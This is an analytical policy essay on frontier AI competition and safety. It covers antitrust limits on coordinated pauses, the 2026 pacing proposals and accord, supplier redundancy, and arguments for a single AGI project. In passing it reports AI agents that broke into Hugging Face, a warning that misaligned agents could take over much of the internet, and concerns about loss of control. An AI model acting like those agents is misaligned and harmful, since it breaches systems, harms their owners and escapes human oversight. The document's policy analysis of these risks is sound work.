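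The evidence from American nuclear power is more reassuring. After states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared these reactors with those that were not sold, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse on measures such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation, and it improved on some of them. One likely reason is that a company selling power at market prices loses revenue whenever its reactor shuts down, which gives it a financial reason to maintain the reactor carefully. But the sales changed the owners' incentives more than they changed the number of rivals, and very rare accidents would not show up in data from about a hundred reactors.

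Banking research is divided on whether competition makes banks safer. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses a nineteenth-century American rule that required a new bank to have twice as much capital if its town had more than 6,000 people. Towns just above and just below the limit were otherwise similar, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Where entry was easier, banks lent more, took more risk and failed more often. This fits the theory that banks expecting large future profits take less risk because they have more to lose. In the AGI race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms with good prospects may be safer for the same reason.

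*Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with more concentrated banking systems had fewer crises, but so did countries with fewer restrictions on competition. Both can be true because a market with a few large banks may still be open to new ones. A concentration index is therefore a poor measure of competitive pressure, in AI as well as in banking.

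Which industry is the best guide to AI depends on who can see the danger and who pays for it.

| Industry | Who can see unsafe work? | Who bears the harm? | What does the firm stand to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle inspection | Hardly anyone, once the car has passed | People who breathe the exhaust | Customers, if it is strict |
| Nuclear power | Government inspectors at the plant | The public, in a serious accident | Revenue for every day the reactor is shut |
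| Banking | Supervisors, and depositors to some extent | Depositors or their insurer, borrowers and other banks | The owners' capital and future profits |
| Frontier AI | Customers for some faults, mostly only staff for training and internal use | Customers for some faults, outsiders for misuse or loss of control | Sales and legal damages, up to what it can pay |

An AI agent that deletes a customer's files is a little like a reactor that keeps shutting down, since both cost the firm money. A model that helps criminals is more like a lenient inspection station. The comparison with nuclear power fails for such harms and for dangerous training runs that no outsider can see. A regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear plants and can shut reactors down, but frontier developers have no comparable supervision. Hausman's result may depend on that supervision as much as on market incentives.

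### The missing comparison

No study has observed the same AI developers under different numbers of rivals. Comparing 2023 with 2026 would not isolate the effect of competition, because over those years the models also became more dangerous, new laws took effect and the companies grew much larger. If OpenAI spends more on safety now than it did when it had fewer strong competitors, that may only be because it has more risks to manage.

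A better study would use the sudden arrival of a competitor, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Researchers could compare developers whose products R1 directly threatened with those it hardly affected, before and after its release. They would need to know how long each company tested a finished model, how much computing power it devoted to safety, and how often it delayed a release. Developers do not publish these figures consistently. With only three or four companies at the frontier, researchers could detect only a large effect, even with complete records.

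## Can rival developers agree on safety limits and stay independent?

A developer that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals, which is why OpenAI followed its September pause with a call for shared rules. If all frontier developers slowed down together, none would fall behind. But an agreement among competitors to develop more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, which competition (antitrust) law treats as one of the most serious violations.

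### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, without asking whether they had a good purpose. Felstead (2025) applies these rules to AI developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

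| What the developers agree to do | Example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Exchange accident reports or ways of attacking models | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Adopt common testing standards | Use the same test for help with weapons | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Limit their pace | Stop training when a model fails a test | Possibly illegal per se |
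| Coordinate release dates | Hold back new models until spring | Possibly illegal per se, and even exchanging planned dates is risky |
| Fix prices or divide customers | Set a minimum price to pay for safety research | Illegal per se |

In 2014 guidance, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted such sharing from antitrust law, but the exemption covers cybersecurity threats, not AI safety in general. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that the agencies' reasoning should also apply to AI.

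The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research ventures and standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it may not cover a joint pause.

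The antitrust agencies' general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped developers agree on safety limits, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines contained "safety zones" for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, or that left at least three independent research efforts able to compete with theirs. Frontier developers would have struggled to qualify, because Anthropic and OpenAI alone receive 86% of American enterprises' spending on model APIs, and an agreement among all the leading developers would leave no comparable rivals outside it. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026.

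Felstead thinks that courts would uphold most safety cooperation but that legal uncertainty discourages companies from trying it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of American developers failing to work together against distillation by Chinese companies. Regulators might hesitate to allow such cooperation because distillation helps followers keep up, so a joint effort to block it could protect the leaders' market position while also keeping dangerous capabilities from being copied.

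### Why a joint pause is legally risky

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed coordinated pausing, which Felstead uses to show how the legal risk varies. Under their proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops working on it and other developers stop working on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and taken precautions.

If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the developers sign a contract to pause, a court could well treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, which tells all the developers when to stop, are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so only a pause required by law would avoid the problem.

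To work, a pause needs firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, but all of these help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also doubts that safety would be an adequate defence. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

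Courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers. A pause could cover only models that fail a test, whereas the engineers tried to stop price competition throughout their profession. The harm from an AI catastrophe would also fall largely on people who had never bought the product. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. It could ask the Justice Department in advance whether the department would sue, but a favourable answer would not bind the department later or stop state governments or customers from suing.

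### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to take this risk, preferably with the government's help. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do. Amodei warned that more capable agents with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

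The essay proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do so whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not propose halting progress.

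In a television interview reported in 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei suggested that evaluators could say how fast they could keep up, which might help set a maximum speed. He also said that the government had to be present when companies discussed the pace of releases.

Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also responded favourably that day. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

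Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the public exchange on 12 September and a July statement by senior employees of several developers, who said they faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

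The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They will probably find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Courts have refused to treat similar behaviour by competitors as a conspiracy without further evidence, and an executive who praises a rival's essay has not obviously promised to do anything. Private messages containing firm commitments would make the case much stronger. Even if the case fails, it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep the companies from discussing specific limits.

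### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection:

- Controls within the company on its frontier models.
- Internal monitoring.
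- Audits by an independent outside body, which checks whether the controls work.
- A committee of the company's board, which reviews the internal and external auditors' reports.

The Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some signatories were already meeting part of its terms. Under the four layers, each company mainly polices itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

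Since each company applies the controls to its own models, the Accord raises few antitrust problems, but it also does little to reduce racing between them. Its main value may be in getting developers used to outside auditors, who would be needed for any later agreement on the pace of development. The text does not rule out turning the steps into law.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. Constantin reported that, under their proposal, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

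They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

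Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it as a measure would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it much better at predicting text. That would be awkward, since OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, before its wider pause in September.

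The law probably treats these two parts of the proposal differently. A shared measure of capability is a technical standard, which competitors can usually develop together. A promise not to build anything above a certain score is closer to a limit on output. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, avoids this problem by asking for legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and wider limits on the pace of the frontier.

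### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the leading companies want relief from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published before the September essay, compares Anthropic's safety proposals to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps out cheaper generics.

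The leading developers could profit from a joint slowdown. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month until a rival overtakes it. If that happens after six months, the developer loses $100 million. If all the developers agree to work at half speed and the model stays ahead for twelve months, the developer makes $800 million. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the developers would have a reason to want the agreement even if it did nothing for safety.

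Critics also say that a slowdown could strengthen the leaders just as many others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports. This depends on whom the limit covers. Take a follower that is six months behind, and assume that leaders and followers normally progress at the same speed:

| Who has to slow to half speed? | What happens to the six-month gap |
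|---|---|
| Nobody | It stays at six months |
| Everyone | It grows to twelve months |
| Only the leaders | The follower catches up after twelve months |

The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a speed limit that applies equally to everyone. A limit on the leaders alone would increase pluralism, but it could also let a less careful developer reach the frontier. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

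Amodei denies trying to hold back smaller companies. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed some of its own training.

The main reply to the critics is that restraint by one company achieves little. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, but no developer did. In Gan's race model, a near-complete stop by one of three developers brings only about a quarter of the safety gain from a common limit. Amodei is more hopeful about setting an example, because job candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices put pressure on other companies to copy those practices. That may work for evaluators and published reports,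 which cost fairly little, but it seems much less likely to persuade a competitor to give up months of progress.

### Terms for a safer agreement

Both sides have a point, so the terms of an agreement matter more than the motives behind it. Public supervision would help most. Brookings suggests two models from other industries. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, which writes rules for American financial firms, and a federal energy regulator supervises NERC, an electricity industry body that sets standards to prevent blackouts. In both cases the industry supplies the expertise and a public body can enforce the rules.

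A supervisor could create new problems if it worked in secret. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House refused in August to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and shared it only with selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

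Members of an agreement on the pace of development should publish the tests that trigger a pause, the conditions for ending it and the reasons for each decision. Any developer that accepts the terms should be able to join and help write the tests. Otherwise, the founding members could choose tests that suit their own models. Auditors could keep each member's prices, customer lists and release plans from the others.

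Expiry dates would make it harder for a temporary safety measure to become a permanent cartel. Felstead proposes amending the research Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. For example, a pause might end after 90 days unless a public body renewed it. But developers could use the 90 days to prepare their next training runs and then all start at once. Gradual limits on the size of new runs would reduce that risk.

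Congress would probably have to act before developers could safely adopt a binding limit on pace. They can already share accident reports and develop common tests, and have little reason to wait.

### Common tests and common blind spots

Coordination could also make developers more alike. Their safety tests could have the same gaps even if they keep competing and building different products, as Felstead plausibly expects.

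Suppose four developers' models have the same dangerous flaw. Each developer's own test has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A better test that they design together has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, but if it misses the flaw in one model, it misses it in all four.

| Tests used | At least one developer misses the flaw | All four miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own test | 59% | 0.16% |
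| The common test only | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 5.9% | 0.016% |

The common test is a large improvement for a weakest-link risk, but for a redundancy risk, using it in place of the developers' own tests would make a joint failure about sixty times as likely. Using both is better than using either alone, provided the developers' own tests have different gaps. A common standard should therefore be a minimum, and an agreement could require each developer to run at least one serious test of its own design.

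Sharing evaluators creates a similar risk. If one organisation places staff inside every frontier developer, it can spread good practices quickly, but its blind spots spread too. Rotating evaluators between companies, or using two organisations with different methods, would help.

Developers also need to remain free to disagree. A company that thinks the common limit is too loose should be able to stop earlier, publish its reasons and criticise the other members' models. If members treated the group's approval as permission to release, one mistaken decision could put the same danger into several companies' products.

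## How many developers would be enough?

The number of developers needed for safety depends on the purpose. A customer that wants a backup in case its supplier fails needs two. Comparing answers from two developers' models can also reveal an error when the answers differ, but it cannot show which model is wrong. Settling that by majority takes three.

Each purpose needs one more developer if it has to survive the loss of one:

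| Purpose | Minimum | Minimum after allowing for one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to another supplier | 2 | 3 |
| Noticing that a model may be wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Outvoting a faulty model | 3 | 4 |
| Restraining a developer that misuses its power | 2, if they are similarly strong and answer to different people | 3, on the same conditions |

Two models can be enough for a safety check if wrongly refusing a request does little harm. Suppose each model wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If both models must approve, 1% of dangerous requests get through, but 19% of harmless ones are refused. If two of three models must approve, each error rate is 2.8%. A virus laboratory might reasonably choose the two-model check, and a hospital might reasonably choose the three-model one. Real models' errors overlap, so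 neither arrangement would work this well.

More developers also mean that each needs less spare capacity. If n equal developers share the market and one fails, each of the others has to increase its output by 1/(n − 1). That is 100% with two developers, 50% with three and 25% with five.

### A second supplier is not yet a backup

In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Claude was then the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude there, as saying that installing a different model is simple. The Pentagon allowed that long because staff had to remove each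 of Claude's connections to other software, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Users also knew Claude's typical mistakes and would have to learn the new model's.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in May that the department would "never again" depend on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The department had just signed agreements with seven companies, which Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Only OpenAI and Google are clearly frontier developers, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon mainly supply chips or cloud services. The seven agreements may therefore provide little more than two independent sources of the most capable models.

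The same episode shows a drawback of having several suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified networks within hours of the decision against Anthropic, although it added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. A developer's refusal has little effect if a rival will do the work. If five developers would each independently refuse a dangerous request 70% of the time, all five would refuse only 17% of the time.

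### Strength and control

The number of rivals matters less than their strength in restraining a powerful developer. Four rivals that each had a tenth of the leader's computing power would struggle to stop it, even if they worked together. A single rival with 80% of the leader's computing power would be a much better check.

It also matters who can give the developers orders. An export order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. The letter containing the order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the concern was a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the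 government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

Customers still had alternatives, because the order covered neither Anthropic's older models nor other developers. Access returned after about two weeks. By then Anthropic had promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and the government could still intervene again, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. All the frontier developers are American, so a similar order to all of them could have left foreign customers with no frontier model.

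Common ownership could have the same effect without an order. In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares to a new public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund could spread the profits from AI more fairly, but it would make one institution the largest owner of every leading developer. Unless the law limited the fund's voting rights, the companies might no longer act independently of one another.

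### Five developers on paper

A hypothetical market shows how shared dependencies reduce the useful number of developers. It has five, called A to E:

- A and B rent from the same cloud company.
- B and C are subject to the same government's export rules.
- E builds its model on D's open weights.

| Event | Developers lost | Developers left | How many of those left are independent of each other? |
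|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud fails | A and B | C, D and E | 2, because D and E share weights |
| The government stops exports | B and C | A, D and E | 2, because D and E share weights |
| D's weights turn out to be faulty | D and E | A, B and C | 2, because B shares a cloud with A and a government with C |

Any one event leaves three companies, no more than two of them independent, and all three events together would leave no companies. A customer could still switch after any one event. After a cloud failure or an export order, however, a vote among the remaining models would be unreliable, because D and E could make the same mistake and outvote the third. A vote among A, B and C would still work, since sharing a cloud or a government does not make their models wrong in the same way.

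If each event has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of losing at least two developers that year is 14%. With five fully independent developers, each with a 5% chance of failing that year, it would be 2.3%.

A sixth developer that also used D's weights would not raise the figures in the last column. Giving B a second cloud would not raise them either, although four companies instead of three would then survive a cloud failure. But if E trained its own model from scratch, at least three independent developers would remain after any one of the events. The best remedy depends on which dependency is the bottleneck, and that can't be determined from the number of companies.

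### The case for a single project

Some people would instead merge the leading developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest argument for this in "IV. The Project", an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps a joint venture of developers, cloud companies and the state, with the companies free to develop civilian uses later.

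The argument for a state project begins with espionage. A private company probably cannot stop a determined government from stealing its model's weights, and after a theft the company's own precautions no longer protect anyone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer. A state project could vet its staff, guard its data centres and use the intelligence services.

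Aschenbrenner also thinks no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while developers' special governance arrangements failed their first test. Finally, a single project with a lead over China could use part of that lead to work on safety without asking its rivals to slow down too. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would do this well, but considers the alternative worse.

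Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the same three issues and very tentatively reaches a different conclusion.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation might do so too, and a merger would also end competition to look safer. It could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. For illustration, if the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 30, the lead is six months. If pooling American computing power cuts the 24 months to 18, the lead doubles to a year, which leaves more time to pause. But if China responds with its own merger and cuts its time to 21 months, the lead shrinks to three months. A project created to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment.

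**Security.** A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would be a more valuable target. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single project would be safer only if its own risk stayed below 27% despite the heavier attacks it would attract. Forethought doubts that security requires a merger, because governments could also protect several companies.

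A single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival to expose its misconduct or hidden loyalties in its models. It would also have closer ties to the government and less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Safeguards could help, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But the project's leaders could abandon these safeguards more easily than if its commercial survival depended on them.

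Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It says it could be wrong if, for example, only a single project can be secured or regulation fails to restrain competing companies. Its guess also reflects a belief that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause catastrophe, so someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept Forethought's reasoning and still prefer one project.

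The two sides disagree most about whether existing checks on government would still work. Aschenbrenner points out that nobody restrains the American military by giving private companies nuclear weapons. That is a good reply to people who want competing companies to check the state. But it relies on existing checks, such as soldiers' ability to refuse illegal orders, and advanced AI could do the soldiers' work. The case for a single project therefore holds only if new checks are in place before the project becomes powerful.

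In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no side on centralization but describes what checks on such a project might be. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over new training runs. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenters would have a protected channel for raising concerns. Each approach to safety would get its own team, which would keep some of the variety that separate companies provide. These measures would not give customers another supplier or restrain a president who controlled the board.

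A single project might also come about without a merger. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president take control of so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute this. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues, in reply to Aschenbrenner, that a government can keep its military applications secret without controlling the whole industry.

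### Number or independence?

Policies can protect the number of developers, their independence, or both.

| Policy | Effect on the number at the frontier | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | Prevents some losses | Prevents some losses |
| Limits on cloud companies' stakes and contract rights | None, or fewer if developers lose funding | Higher |
| Portability between providers | None | Higher for customers |
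| Public computing power kept as a reserve | None | Higher, unless one government controls all of it |
| Legal limits on shutdown orders | None | Higher |
| A publicly funded developer | One more, if it can keep up | Depends on its freedom from the government |

Merger control works best against mergers between large developers. A merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by twice the product of the two companies' percentage market shares. If two of four equal developers combined, the index would rise from 2,500 to 3,750. If a company with 30% of the market bought one with 1%, the index would rise by only 60 points, even if the smaller company had the most original safety research in the industry. That is less than the 100-point increase needed for a presumption of harm under American guidelines.

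Many deals are also not mergers. In an acquihire, a company takes on a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, as Microsoft did with Inflection. The Federal Trade Commission's top antitrust official said in March that some of these deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Since late 2023, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies. They placed nearly all of these deals outside merger law, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026).

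WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that American antitrust agencies can investigate and challenge deals even when companies have not reported them. Three Democratic senators have asked the agencies to "block or reverse" acquihires that amount to mergers, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). So far the agencies have mostly not intervened. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that they cleared or declined to challenge a series of large AI deals in the first half of 2026. Even strict enforcement could not keep a developer in business if it had run out of money and had no other buyer.

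### Loosening the ties to cloud companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed separating AI infrastructure from AI systems. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, compares this to the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Jayapal's framework would also require AI companies to have federal charters, and unions and the public would get seats on their boards.

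A full separation would stop cloud companies from competing with the developers they supply. It could also make Google DeepMind less independent, because Google owns most of the computing power DeepMind uses, and DeepMind would have to rent it after a split. The charters are a form of licensing, so they could keep newcomers out.

Narrower limits look safer than a cap on shareholdings alone, which would miss the rights that cloud companies have obtained through contracts and could cut off money that developers need. A law could bar a cloud company from learning a rival's release plans, training on the rival's outputs without separate consent, or ending a contract without giving the developer enough notice to move.

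Customers also need to be able to switch providers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) recommends interoperability and public research capacity. The Pentagon is already asking cloud providers to make their services work together. A hospital could go further and send a small share of its routine work to a second model every week. Its staff would learn that model's faults before they had to rely on it, and the hospital would not have to wait months for approvals in an emergency.

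### Public computing power

Lockwood's *The National Security Case for Public AI* quotes the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's definition of public AI, which covers publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, together with regulation like that of a public utility. These parts have different effects on racing. A public data centre adds competitors if it lends its chips to new frontier developers, but it need not add any if it serves outside evaluators or is kept in reserve for emergencies.

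If four developers each served a quarter of demand and could each take on 20% more customers, the failure of one would leave a tenth of total demand unmet. The other three could absorb only 15%. A public reserve of computing capacity large enough to cover the shortfall could run the surviving developers' models until they expanded. Leaving the reserve idle would be expensive, so researchers could use it in normal times. It should not all belong to the government most likely to order a shutdown.

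### Fewer developers and a cautious public one

The race model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described earlier, gives an economic reason to prefer a few well-resourced companies, because they have more to lose from a disaster and can fund safety as well as speed. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation and a cautious public entrant help in some environments.

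The earlier example of a company that raced despite expecting a loss shows why a public developer might make others less inclined to race. The company expected to lose 25 if it won and 100 if a private rival did. If the likely rival were a public project with a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 25%, the company would expect to lose 20 if the project won. That is less than the 25 it would expect to lose by winning, so it would do better to let the public project go first.

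A public project works only if it is both careful and capable enough to win, and public ownership guarantees neither. In a passage Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, a commission that advises Congress on China called in 2024 for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project would be public, but it would make the race worse.

UChicago Harris (2026) reports that Switzerland is advancing a safety-first public model of the kind the economists describe. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. A developer of that size is unlikely to slow OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would also add little competitive pressure at the frontier. It could still train researchers, serve public bodies and keep operating during an American export order.

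Two strong private developers and a public one would be just enough for a majority vote. A fourth would allow for the loss of one, and it would add more independence if it were outside American jurisdiction than if it were another American company renting computing power from the same cloud providers.

If the current three or four frontier developers survive, governments can make them more independent without encouraging another to join the race. They can limit what cloud companies demand in contracts, require portability for critical services, and pay for a reserve of computing power. Legal limits on shutdown orders would cost even less. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. If each order required written reasons, an expiry date and quick court review, the government could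 still stop a dangerous model, but would find it harder to act against a developer that had only displeased it.
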